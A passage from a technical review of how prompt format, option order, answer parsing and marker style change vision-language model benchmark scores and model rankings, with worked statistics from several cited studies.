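The table shows the results on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures. A valid reply is exactly one of the allowed labels, so "A." is invalid. All figures are percentages.

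| Model | Release | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Valid replies in the lowest format | Correct among those replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 2025 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 100 | 77 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 2025 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 85 |
| Phi-4 | 2025 | 83.0 | 68.3 | 85 | 80 |
| Qwen-2-VL | 2024 | 86.8 | 35.8 | 44 | 81 |
| LLaVA-OV | 2024 | 91.1 | 3.8 | 4 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5 | 2024 | 81.1 | 0.0 | 0 | |
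| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 0 | |

The largest drops come from invalid replies. LLaVA-OV scored 89.9%, the best result of the seven models, when the options were formatted with uppercase letters, dots and commas. With lowercase letters in double brackets, separated by line breaks, it scored 42.4% and came second-last. Only 47.5% of its replies in that format were valid, but about 89% of those were correct, so the format probably did not make it worse at understanding pictures.

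Option labels can also affect accuracy when almost all replies are valid. With Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, more than 99% of LLaVA-OV's replies were valid, yet its accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 91.1% for uppercase letters in the same layout. Rosenthal and colleagues found that Roman numerals made this model favor certain positions in the list of options.

To estimate which features mattered overall, they fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each pair of model and dataset its own starting level. Compared with lowercase letters, uppercase letters raised accuracy by about 6 points and numbers lowered it by about 10. Double brackets lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with a single bracket. The separator had no significant effect.

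The penalty for numbering the options is an average over models with very different results. Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 produced no valid replies with numbers. On A-OKVQA, none of the other five models lost as much as two points when numbers replaced lowercase letters, and some gained. The average therefore overstates the risk for most models and badly understates it for Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

The effect also appeared on questions where the models had been confident. The researchers ranked questions by a model's internal score for the correct label in the dataset's usual format, then compared the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. On V\*Bench, a test with high-resolution pictures, LLaVA-OV lost accuracy about equally in all three groups. Qwen-2-VL lost the most on the questions where it had been most confident.

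The method produces part of this second pattern. Questions with a high score for the correct label are mostly ones the model got right, so accuracy in that group can fall much further than it can rise. The result still shows that some answers change even when they are not borderline. A model may give the correct label a high score and still write it in an invalid form.

The study also tested three corrections for known biases. PriDe estimates how much a model favors each label and adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly. Position-invariant accuracy (PIA) reweights the score by how often the model chose each option. The cloze method removes the option list and checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability.

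Rosenthal and colleagues compared the ranking of the seven models under each correction with their ranking by average accuracy over all 48 formats. On A-OKVQA, three models had the same place in both rankings under the uncorrected standard format, compared with two under PriDe, two under PIA and none under the cloze method. The researchers conclude that none of the corrections works.

Rank correlation, which also gives credit for near misses, is more favorable. On A-OKVQA it was 0.32 for both the standard format and PIA, 0.57 for the cloze method and 0.86 for PriDe. The 48-format average is also a questionable reference, because it counts invalid replies as wrong, whereas PriDe and the cloze method always select an option. PriDe ranked LLaVA-OV first with 91.4%, close to that model's best score in any format, while the average ranked it third. PriDe therefore looks more useful than the study's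 conclusion suggests, although it needs a fixed number of options and so couldn't handle V\*Bench.

### What a flip rate measures

Rotating the options cancels out order effects in an average, but it doesn't show how often individual answers change. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured this in 18 models that were available in May 2026. Six are proprietary, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, and 12 are open. Each model answered each item under six orderings. The flip rate is the share of items for which the six answers are not all the same:

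flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[the six answers to item i differ].

Here N is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 if any of the six answers differs from the others and 0 if all six are the same. When the options are reordered, the researchers compare the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because the correct letter changes too.

The table gives flip rates in percent. Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B is the smallest model in the study.

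| What changes place | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | ChatGPT 5.5 | Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 9 | 79 |
| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 23 | 72 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 26 | 41 |
| Images in a set | 24 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 24 | 84 |
| Mean of the five | 35 | 13 | 19 | 62 |

A model can have a high flip rate and a stable accuracy, because gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy but all count towards the flip rate. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two orderings, getting questions 1 to 6 right under the first and questions 3 to 8 right under the second. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but its answers to questions 1, 2, 7 and 8 have changed, so the flip rate is at least 40%. If it also switches from one wrong option to another on question 9, the flip rate is at least 50%.

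Using six orderings raises the flip rate further, because an item counts as flipped if even one answer differs. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently for each ordering, all six answers agree on about 0.95⁶ = 74% of items, so the flip rate is about 26%. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of orderings are therefore not comparable.

Accuracy in the study changed much less than one might expect from the flip rates. Across 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering, a single run averaged 62.9%. The most favorable orderings would have given 67.4% and the least favorable 58.0%. Taking the majority answer from all six orderings gave 64.0%.

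### Flips without any reordering

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues sent the same prompts six times to two Gemini models, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The table compares the flip rates for these repeated prompts with the rates for six different orderings, in percent. MedFrameQA has questions about sets of medical images, and the MedXpertQA questions come with passages of medical evidence.

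| Test and model | Identical prompt | Different orderings |
|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3 | 10 |
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Flash 3 | 10 | 14 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 20 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Flash 3 | 15 | 21 |

On MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, repeating the same prompt produced between a quarter and half as many flips as reordering did. On the medical images, reordering clearly added flips for Gemini-Pro 3.1. For Gemini-Flash 3, the difference could be chance, since it is four points on 195 items and the standard error is about 3.3 points if the two rates are independent. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, repeating the same prompt caused nearly as many flips as reordering did.

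The other 16 models have no matching control. In a separate check, the researchers sent the same prompt three times to each of the six proprietary models. The replies disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7, 29% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. A majority vote over the repeats changed the reordering flip rates by no more than four points, so random variation doesn't seem to explain all the flips. But ChatGPT 5.5's flip rate of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of its answers depend on order.

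The averages have two other limits as evidence about vision. The first three kinds of reordering in the table use text-only questions, so the overall mean of 35% mostly reflects performance on text. When reordering images in a set, the researchers excluded items that refer to a picture by its position, because moving the pictures would change the correct answer. This left only 18 of the 70 items from one of the two datasets. The two datasets have equal weight, so those 18 items determine half of the 24% average.

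Reordering the options may matter more when a question includes an image. Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 29% of the problems in MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, compared with 10% on the text-only MMLU-Pro. This may also be because the MathVision problems are harder for the model, and its answers are more likely to change when it is unsure.

Asking Gemini-Pro 3.1 to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 30% to 18%. The same method had no effect on MathVision. Raising the reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens also reduced the flip rate on MedXpertQA, from 41% to 28%.

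*Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, by Wei, Liao and colleagues, also found that order matters. It tested fourteen models on three benchmarks, and both the order of the options and the order of image and text affected the answers.

Order can also push answers in a particular direction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same evidence, different judgments*, gave models an image and a text that contradicted each other and swapped only their positions. Placing the image last consistently moved answers toward what the image showed. Such changes need not cancel out. Placing the image last should raise accuracy when the text is wrong and lower it when the image is misleading.

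A low flip rate isn't always a good sign because, as with PARC's consistency score, a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect result. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of reworded questions about medical images, recommends testing whether a model relies on the image as well as whether its answers are stable.

### Are newer models steadier?

| | *Promptception* | Rosenthal and colleagues | Paruchuri and colleagues |
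|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions, roles, layout and answer form | Labels, delimiters and separators | Order of options, evidence and images |
| Models | Ten, from 2024 | Seven small open models, from 2023 to 2025 | 18, available in May 2026 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Share of items with any change in six answers |
| Size of effect | 1 to 5 points for surface changes on MMStar, and up to 43 for all prompts | 1.5 to 87 points on A-OKVQA, depending on the model | 13% to 62% of items, depending on the model |

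The last row mixes two kinds of quantity, so it doesn't show that order matters more than wording. The difference between the first two columns also depends on scoring. *Promptception* used a second model to interpret replies that a simple program couldn't read, while Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only exact labels.

Newer models seem less sensitive to changes in labels and punctuation. On A-OKVQA, the gap between the best and worst format fell from 51 points for Qwen-2-VL to 3 for Qwen-2.5-VL, its successor at the same size of 7 billion parameters. The gap fell from 81 points for Phi-3.5 to 15 for Phi-4. Most of this improvement comes from the newer models giving valid replies in more formats.

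The evidence on order is less direct, because Paruchuri and colleagues didn't include earlier generations of models. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between capability and flip rate. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that always answers correctly never flips, and the researchers estimated capability from the same answers. Larger models also flipped less, up to a point. The mean flip rate fell from 62% to 31% between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5-VL models, but it stayed between 38% and 42% for InternVL3.5 models with 4 to 38 billion parameters. A better test of progress would compare an older and a newer model on items that are about equally hard for both, and would repeat identical prompts for each model.

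## Scoring answers without mistaking format errors for inability

When LLaVA-OV fell from first place to second-last in Rosenthal and colleagues' study, most of the lost points came from replies in a form that the scoring program rejected. The score had mixed two quantities: how often the program could use a reply, and how often the usable replies were right. Let r be the parse rate, meaning the share of replies from which the program gets an answer. Let a be the accuracy among those replies, and g the average credit for all the others. The score is then

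S = r · a + (1 − r) · g.

The evaluator's choice of g affects how sensitive a model appears to be to prompt format. Suppose a model answers four-option questions in two formats. Its replies are readable 95% of the time in the first format and 50% of the time in the second, and 80% of the readable replies are correct in each. If unreadable replies count as wrong, as in Rosenthal and colleagues' study, the scores are 76% and 40%. If the program replaces them with random choices, as the official BLINK parser did for Lee and colleagues, the scores are 77.3% and 52.5%. If it skips them, as Gao and colleagues did, both scores are 80%. The measured prompt sensitivity is therefore 36 points, 25 points or zero for the same replies.

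### Four ways to score a reply

Suppose the question is where the bowl is after the robot's last action. The options are A (on the countertop), B (in the sink), C (in the fridge) and D (on the floor), and B is correct. The table shows how three scoring methods would treat five possible replies. The pattern used here matches the first option letter that stands alone as a capital.

| Reply | Exact match with "B" | Pattern extraction | Judge model |
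|---|---|---|---|
| B | Right | Right | Right |
| B. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| In the sink | Wrong | Unreadable | Right |
| A robot moved the bowl, so B | Wrong | Wrong, reads "A" | Right |
| A or B | Wrong | Wrong, reads "A" | Depends on the judge |

Exact-match scoring makes a model appear more sensitive to prompt format whenever a format changes how the model punctuates or introduces its answer. It can also hide sensitivity, because if the expected answer is a bare letter, a model that never writes one scores zero in every format, even when the format changes which option it chooses.

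Pattern extraction recovers answers from many of those replies, but a poorly written pattern also records answers the model didn't give. In the fourth row, the program mistakes the article "a" for option A. A format that encourages full sentences would then produce extra A's, and the score would rise or fall depending on how often A is correct. The parse rate doesn't reveal this error because the program did find an answer.

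A third method ignores the model's written reply and instead compares the probabilities the model gives to each option as a continuation of the prompt. The most probable option counts as the answer. Every item gets an answer, so the method hides a model's inability to write a usable reply. It also makes scores sensitive to prompt format when a prompt leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an option, because the options are then compared at a point where the model was unlikely to write any of them.

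A judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. It handles paraphrase well. However, it may also accept a reply that no ordinary program could use or one that hedges between two options, and its errors may vary with the style of the reply.

### Twelve templates and a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six text-only benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the answers.

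The largest change was in Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When the researchers compared option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they used the judge instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The low end of that range is chance level for four options, which suggests that the probabilities carried almost no information in some templates. One template specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will start with "I", so if the scorer compares the probabilities of the option letters at that point, small accidental differences will decide the answer.

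The table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates. Each figure is the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Rigid method | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
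| GPQA Diamond | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | |
| MATH | Extraction and algebra | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | | | 0.81 |

The third and fourth columns give the fair comparison, because option probabilities were available only for the four open models, and adding three stronger models makes the ranking easier to reproduce. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation among the open models was still only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. Rigid scoring caused much of the disagreement, but the ranking of similar models remained unstable on this benchmark.

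Hua and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that rigid methods miss valid answers. This fits NarrativeQA, where the models answer questions about stories in their own words and the rigid method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". It fits the three multiple-choice benchmarks less well, because a model scored on option probabilities never writes an answer that a program could miss. On those benchmarks, the result shows that option probabilities were a poor measure for these templates, but not how often an ordinary parser would have misread the replies.

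On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge brought no real gain over the rule-based program, which extracts the final expression and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the correct one. Good rules can apparently be enough, although the prompts also included worked examples that showed the models how to present an answer, and some of the twelve templates differed only in those examples.

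Newer models don't fully explain this either. Llama 2 7B belongs to the family in which Sclar and colleagues found their largest gap. It averaged 37% with rigid scoring and 56% with the judge, and its standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 points with rigid scoring to 1.8 with the judge.

Three students also marked 3,600 answers by hand, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for average scores, but the outcome changed with the template on the other 27% of questions. A small effect per template is enough to produce that figure. If each of the twelve independently produced an unusual outcome 2.6%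 of the time, about 27% of questions would show a change.

Overall, the judge agreed well with the students (Cohen's κ = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On NarrativeQA, κ was only 0.67, but the students agreed with one another about as poorly there.

A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same averages on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash's own answers, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them and 2.0 points when Gemini did. Most of the apparent sensitivity to templates in the 2.0-point figure therefore came from the choice of judge.

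### Why score shifts remained in *Promptception*

*Promptception* checked its scoring and still found large shifts in results between prompts. It compared the answer letters that its program extracted on MMStar with the letters a person would infer from the replies. The two matched in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o.

If the 99.3% extraction accuracy held for every prompt, misread replies could change each GPT-4o score by at most 0.7 points and the gap between two prompts by at most 1.4. Extraction errors therefore can't explain most of the 6.8-point gap between GPT-4o's scores with a bare letter and with "Answer: B". For the open models, random variation is also too small to explain the larger shifts, since the standard deviation across three runs on MMStar was below 0.3 points.

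However, a low overall error rate can hide a failure in one format. With 59 image prompts of equal size, a 0.7% error rate could in principle come from a single prompt in which the program misread 41% of the replies. The check also covered only two of the stronger models, and some of the largest drops were in small ones. On MVBench, InternVL2.5-1B scored 58.1% with the plain instruction to reply "Answer: B", and 37.0% when the prompt added a warning about penalties. MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored 53.7% when told to respond only with the letter of the best choice, but 44.9% when told to respond only with the correct option, formatted as a letter. People would read these two instructions as the same request, but the second might lead a model to write out the option's text. Finding out whether it did would require reading the replies.

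The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With the GPT judge, the models' standard deviations on ARC-Challenge were between 0.4 and 1.1 points. The highest and lowest of twelve normally distributed values typically differ by about 3.3 standard deviations, so the corresponding gaps are roughly 1.2 to 3.4 points. Surface changes in *Promptception* produced gaps of 1.2 to 5.2 points on MMStar. The much larger shifts came mostly from prompts that changed the task or let the model reason, and a better scorer should not remove those shifts.

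Hua and colleagues used only benchmarks without pictures, so it remains open whether pictures make a difference. A direct test would put questions about pictures into the same twelve kinds of template and score each reply twice, once with a strict parser and once with a judge. Rosenthal and colleagues' results suggest that this test would find both replies the parser can't read and real losses of accuracy. Lenient scoring would probably restore most of the points LLaVA-OV lost with double brackets. It could restore almost none of the 31 points lost with Roman numerals, because more than 99% of those replies were already readable.

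### Two Qwen models that change places

In one case in ENACT, we can infer a good deal about the replies from the scores alone. The table gives the four Qwen2.5-VL models' scores on the three-picture items, in percent. Guessing would give a task accuracy of about 50%.

| Model | Forward, task | Forward, pairwise | Inverse, task | Inverse, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.98 | 58.22 | 56.64 | 57.43 |
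| 7B | 22.73 | 26.84 | 70.10 | 70.54 |
| 32B | 51.40 | 67.83 | 39.34 | 63.55 |
| 72B | 71.68 | 78.15 | 75.87 | 77.80 |

The 32B model scores 29 points higher than the 7B model on forward items and 31 points lower on inverse items. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the 7B model is good at inferring actions but very poor at predicting outcomes, and that the 32B model is worse than a coin toss at inferring actions.

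Weak world modeling alone would leave a score near chance, which is 50%. The reported percentages are consistent with 572 items in each direction, which would give a standard error of 2.1 points at 50%. The 7B model's forward score is 13 standard errors below chance and the 32B model's inverse score is five below, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. That leaves unusable replies and a systematic error, the two causes suggested earlier. If the usable replies were right at least half the time, at most 45% of the 7B model's forward replies and 79% of the 32B model's inverse replies were usable.

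Pairwise accuracy helps to separate the two explanations, because Wang and colleagues credit individual steps even when a list has the wrong length. In a forward item, swapping the two later pictures often leaves one step acceptable, since the jump from the starting view to the final picture can include the first action's effect. The percentages imply that GPT-5 received credit for 46 such steps on its 111 failed items, while the 7B model received credit for only 47 on 442. If the 7B model's swapped answers received credit for a step as often as GPT-5's did, only about 113 of its failures were swapped answers, and more than half of all its replies contained nothing to credit.

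By that estimate, about 53% of the 7B model's readable replies were correct. Better parsing would therefore remove the absurd score, but it would not show that the model can predict outcomes.

The 32B model's failures on inverse items look different. When an item has two actions, swapping them normally makes both steps wrong, and GPT-5 got credit for only one step in total across 79 failed items. The 32B model got credit for 277 steps across 347. Answers that list each of the two actions once could hardly earn that much credit, but answers with a missing, repeated or extra number could. The template may have led the model to add extra numbers, because its example answer, [2, 3, 1], has three entries even when the item has only two actions. When the answers are scored by pairwise accuracy, the 7B model's lead on inverse items shrinks from 31 points to 7.

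The four-picture items, whose answers are the same length as the example, are another clue. Adding a picture makes the task harder, and forward pairwise accuracy fell for 27 of the 30 models. It rose for the other three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 26.84% to 43.90%), BAGEL and MiniCPM-o-2.6, which also had the lowest task accuracy on three-picture forward items.

ENACT's rule that models must answer with only a list, and no reasoning, is another possible cause. A model might break the rule by explaining its answer, or follow it and answer with too little reasoning. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to inverse items, where the 7B model did well. The example's length is also an imperfect explanation, because lists that were merely too long should have earned the 7B model more partial credit than it got.

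The raw replies would settle most of this:

- Explanations without a list would implicate the ban on reasoning.
- Lists of three numbers would implicate the example.
- A long run of [1, 2] would point to a habit of copying the given order. The evaluator would then need the answer key, because if the shuffle never leaves the pictures in their original order, this habit scores zero.
- Well-formed lists in both orders that are mostly wrong would point to a real misunderstanding, such as reading the sequence backward.

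Wang and colleagues' evaluation tool takes each answer as text, such as "[2, 1]", and has an option for analyzing wrong cases, so a rerun could collect this evidence with little extra work. Two further runs, one with a two-number example and one that allows reasoning before the list, would test the two candidate causes separately.

### Checking a new set of scores

The same checks work for any benchmark, as long as the evaluator plans them before running the models.

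1. Save the full text of every reply, the answer that the program extracted and the reason the model stopped writing. A length limit can cut off a reply just before its answer.
2. Report the parse rate for each model in each format, next to the score, and state how unreadable replies were counted.
3. Read a random sample by hand from each combination of model and format. Include replies that the program could read, since it may have extracted the wrong answer. If 100 replies contain no misreading, the true rate is probably below 3%.
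4. Rescore the same replies with a more lenient rule, fixed in advance and identical for every model. For ENACT, ignoring code formatting around a list is safe. Deleting a nonexistent third action from it requires a guess about what the model meant, so that result belongs in a separate column. If a judge does the rescoring, compare it with the hand-read sample and with a second judge.
5. Compare the strict and lenient scores across formats. A gap that disappears was a failure to deliver the answer in the required form, which still matters to anyone whose software has to read it. A gap that remains in replies the hand check found readable means that the format changed the model's answers.

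## Testing whether the ranking of models survives

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the order matters more than the scores. Some format effects can't change the order, however large they are, so testing a ranking requires different measurements from testing a score.

### When a format reorders models

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 65% on items that describe actions in sentences. An evaluator then replaces the sentences with predicates. The table gives two possible outcomes, in percent.

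| | Sentences | Predicates, equal losses | Predicates, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 65 | 55 | 63 |
| A's lead | 5 | 5 | −3 |

With equal losses, the predicates make the test ten points harder and A keeps its five-point lead. With unequal losses, B moves ahead. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and format. The score of model m in format f is

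score(m, f) = overall average + model effect(m) + format effect(f) + interaction(m, f).

Subtracting one model's score from another's in the same format cancels out the overall average and the format effect, so only the interaction between model and format can change the gap from one format to another. The ranking reverses only if the leading model loses more ground than its original lead. In the last column, A loses eight points more than B, which is enough to overturn a five-point lead but not a twelve-point one.

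Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) revised their study of option lists as *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*. In it, they identify the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes, as one cause of such interactions. Some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into a single piece. In formats with merged pieces, average accuracy was 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 31 points lower for LLaVA-OV, but 4 points higher for Phi-4. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer kept the letters separate in every format, varied least in accuracy. A model that copied a merged piece into its reply would also fail exact-match scoring, which may be why so many of LLaVA-OV's replies were unreadable.

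The regression in that study can't detect an interaction between model and format because it estimates a single effect of each format feature for all the models, and a shared effect doesn't change their ranking. The estimated effects are also unstable. Numbering the options lowers accuracy by about ten points in the first version of the paper but raises it by about five in the revised version.

### Red circles, blue circles and squares

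Formats can also differ inside the image, because some benchmarks draw markers on it and ask about the marked places. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested how much the look of the markers matters, using two tasks from the visual perception benchmark BLINK. The relative depth task involves identifying which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Semantic correspondence involves matching a marked point on an object in one image to the corresponding point in another.

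The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma 3-4B. The default marker was a small red circle with its label above it. Feng and colleagues drew 16 alternatives, which changed the marker's color, shape or size, or the label's size, position or text (1 and 2 instead of A and B). BLINK has only 224 questions for the two tasks, so they built VPBench, a larger benchmark with 35,088 marked images across all the marker styles.

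Accuracy on the same questions changed by up to 21 points. No marker was best or worst for every model. On VPBench's depth task, Llama 4 Scout was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with blue ones. Changing the marker's size or the position of its label generally had a larger effect than changing color or shape.

The clearest interaction between model and prompt format is on VPBench's correspondence task. When the label text shrank, Llama 4 Scout fell from 57.9% to 40.8% and from third place to sixth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 65.0% to 66.9%. The small text may have been hard for some models to read, in which case the change removed information as well as altering the style. But the Gemini models must have been able to read it, since they did slightly better with it.

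But none of the other 15 alternative markers moved any model by more than one place on the correspondence task, which has a large set of questions. The models that swapped places had default scores only 0.6 to 3.1 points apart.

Feng and colleagues also report that every model had at least one marker with a statistically significant effect. This is much weaker evidence than a drop of 17 points. With 16 comparisons at the 5% level, a model unaffected by markers would still show at least one "significant" effect about 56% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

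### How a small sample tilts a leaderboard

The largest changes in rank occur on BLINK's depth task. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/85, so the table shows them as correct answers out of 85, with the rank in brackets.

| Model | Default marker | Square marker | Larger label text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 (1) | 77 (1) | 73 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 (2) | 65 (5) | 69 (2) |
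| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 (2) | 72 (2) | 65 (5) |
| InternVL3-8B | 65 (4) | 54 (8) | 66 (3) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65 (4) | 66 (3) | 66 (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 (6) | 66 (3) | 61 (7) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (7) | 64 (6) | 62 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60 (8) | 57 (7) | 60 (8) |
| Gemma 3-4B | 45 (9) | 47 (9) | 42 (9) |

InternVL3 drops from fourth place to eighth with the square marker and rises to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, with larger label text. The paper's introduction attributes the rise to the square marker, which is inconsistent with the leaderboard. The rise results from just one more correct answer from InternVL3 and one fewer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the drop results from InternVL3 losing 11 correct answers.

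With the default marker, the models ranked second to eighth are within six answers of one another. A score of 76% on 85 items has a standard error of about 4.6 points, or four answers. Much of this order could therefore change on a new set of questions, even with the same marker.

Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 questions from each VPBench task and from MME, an older and more knowledge-based benchmark. The model rankings changed a great deal between the VPBench samples, and accuracy varied more than on MME. This is partly because scores on the marker tasks are further from 100%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points at 50% accuracy and 3.6 at 85%.

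Someone who wants a particular model to do well can exploit both effects by choosing the marker and the sample together. If they drew 20 random samples of 85 items and kept the one most favorable to the model, its score would typically be about 1.9 standard errors, or almost nine points, above its average. Choosing a marker whose color or shape favors the model can raise the score further. Neither choice looks suspicious, since every benchmark needs a marker and a sample. InternVL3's ranks come from a deliberate demonstration of this manipulation, so they show how far a leaderboard can be pushed rather than how far it typically moves.

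Feng and colleagues saved the images at different levels of JPEG compression that people can hardly tell apart. The model rankings changed considerably on BLINK's depth task, while only one pair of models swapped places on MME. Some of the BLINK changes probably happened because the models' scores were so close that a few altered answers could swap them.

Feng and colleagues suggest using a clearly specified default marker, averaging results over several markers, using larger test sets, and fixing the settings for compression, resolution and numerical precision. They also ask benchmark authors to publish clean images with the marker coordinates, so that others can draw new markers. A fixed marker, such as a red circle, makes a ranking reproducible, but it could still favor models that happen to do well with that marker. Averaging over markers reduces that advantage.

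*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced V²R-Bench, which changes the position, size, orientation and surroundings of objects in an image. It found that 21 models often failed at simple recognition and did better near the edges of an image than at its center.

### Ten models on MMStar

Kendall's tau summarizes how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in the opposite order and no ties,

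τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0.

*Promptception* can serve as a worked example because it gives two MMStar scores for each of its ten models. One is from the plain baseline prompt. The other is a trimmed mean over all the prompts, which drops the model's highest and lowest 10% of scores and averages the rest.

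| Model | Baseline, % | Rank | Trimmed mean, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 | 1 | 67.2 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 | 2 | 61.6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5 | 3 | 60.5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0 | 4 | 55.6 | 4 |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9 | 5 | 53.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 6 | 55.5 | 5 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.9 | 7 | 52.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 | 8 | 53.3 | 6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 | 9 | 43.6 | 10 |
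| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.7 | 10 | 49.2 | 9 |

Ten models make 45 pairs, and four of those pairs change order, so τ = (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82. This value depends on which models are compared. Among the five models ranked fourth to eighth on the baseline, three of the ten pairs change order, so τ is only 0.4. The models at the top and bottom raise the overall figure because their scores are widely spaced.

Tau also gives every reversal the same weight, whether the models were nearly tied or far apart. The next table gives the gap in points between the two models in each changed pair. A positive gap means the first model leads.

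| Pair | Baseline gap | Trimmed-mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo and GPT-4o | +2.4 | −2.3 |
| Molmo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| MiniCPM-V and Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| InternVL2.5-1B and Llama 3.2 | +0.3 | −5.6 |

The difference between two MMStar scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the results are independent. MiniCPM-V and Gemini are therefore too close to call in both rankings. Molmo clearly leads Gemini with the baseline prompt but is tied with it on the trimmed mean. InternVL2.5-1B and Llama 3.2 are tied with the baseline prompt, but Llama clearly leads on the trimmed mean. Molmo and GPT-4o are the only pair in which each model has a noticeable lead in one ranking, and each lead is just 1.3 standard errors. So none of the four pairs gives convincing evidence that the order would reverse on new questions, although the gap shifts by 4.5 to 5.9 points in three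 of them.

Prompt format may not explain all of that shift. Three of the changed pairs include a proprietary model, and *Promptception* gave those models versions of some prompts that allowed written reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini gained about two points each, while every open model scored lower.

A low tau can also mean that the two tests measure different things. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the answer options and had their seven models reply freely, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the multiple-choice ranking on A-OKVQA (τ = 0.09). The two agreed better on V\*Bench (τ = 0.67) and HRBench-4K (τ = 0.52). Answering without options requires recalling an answer instead of recognizing one, so these figures are weak evidence about sensitivity to format.

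### Spread across formats and within items

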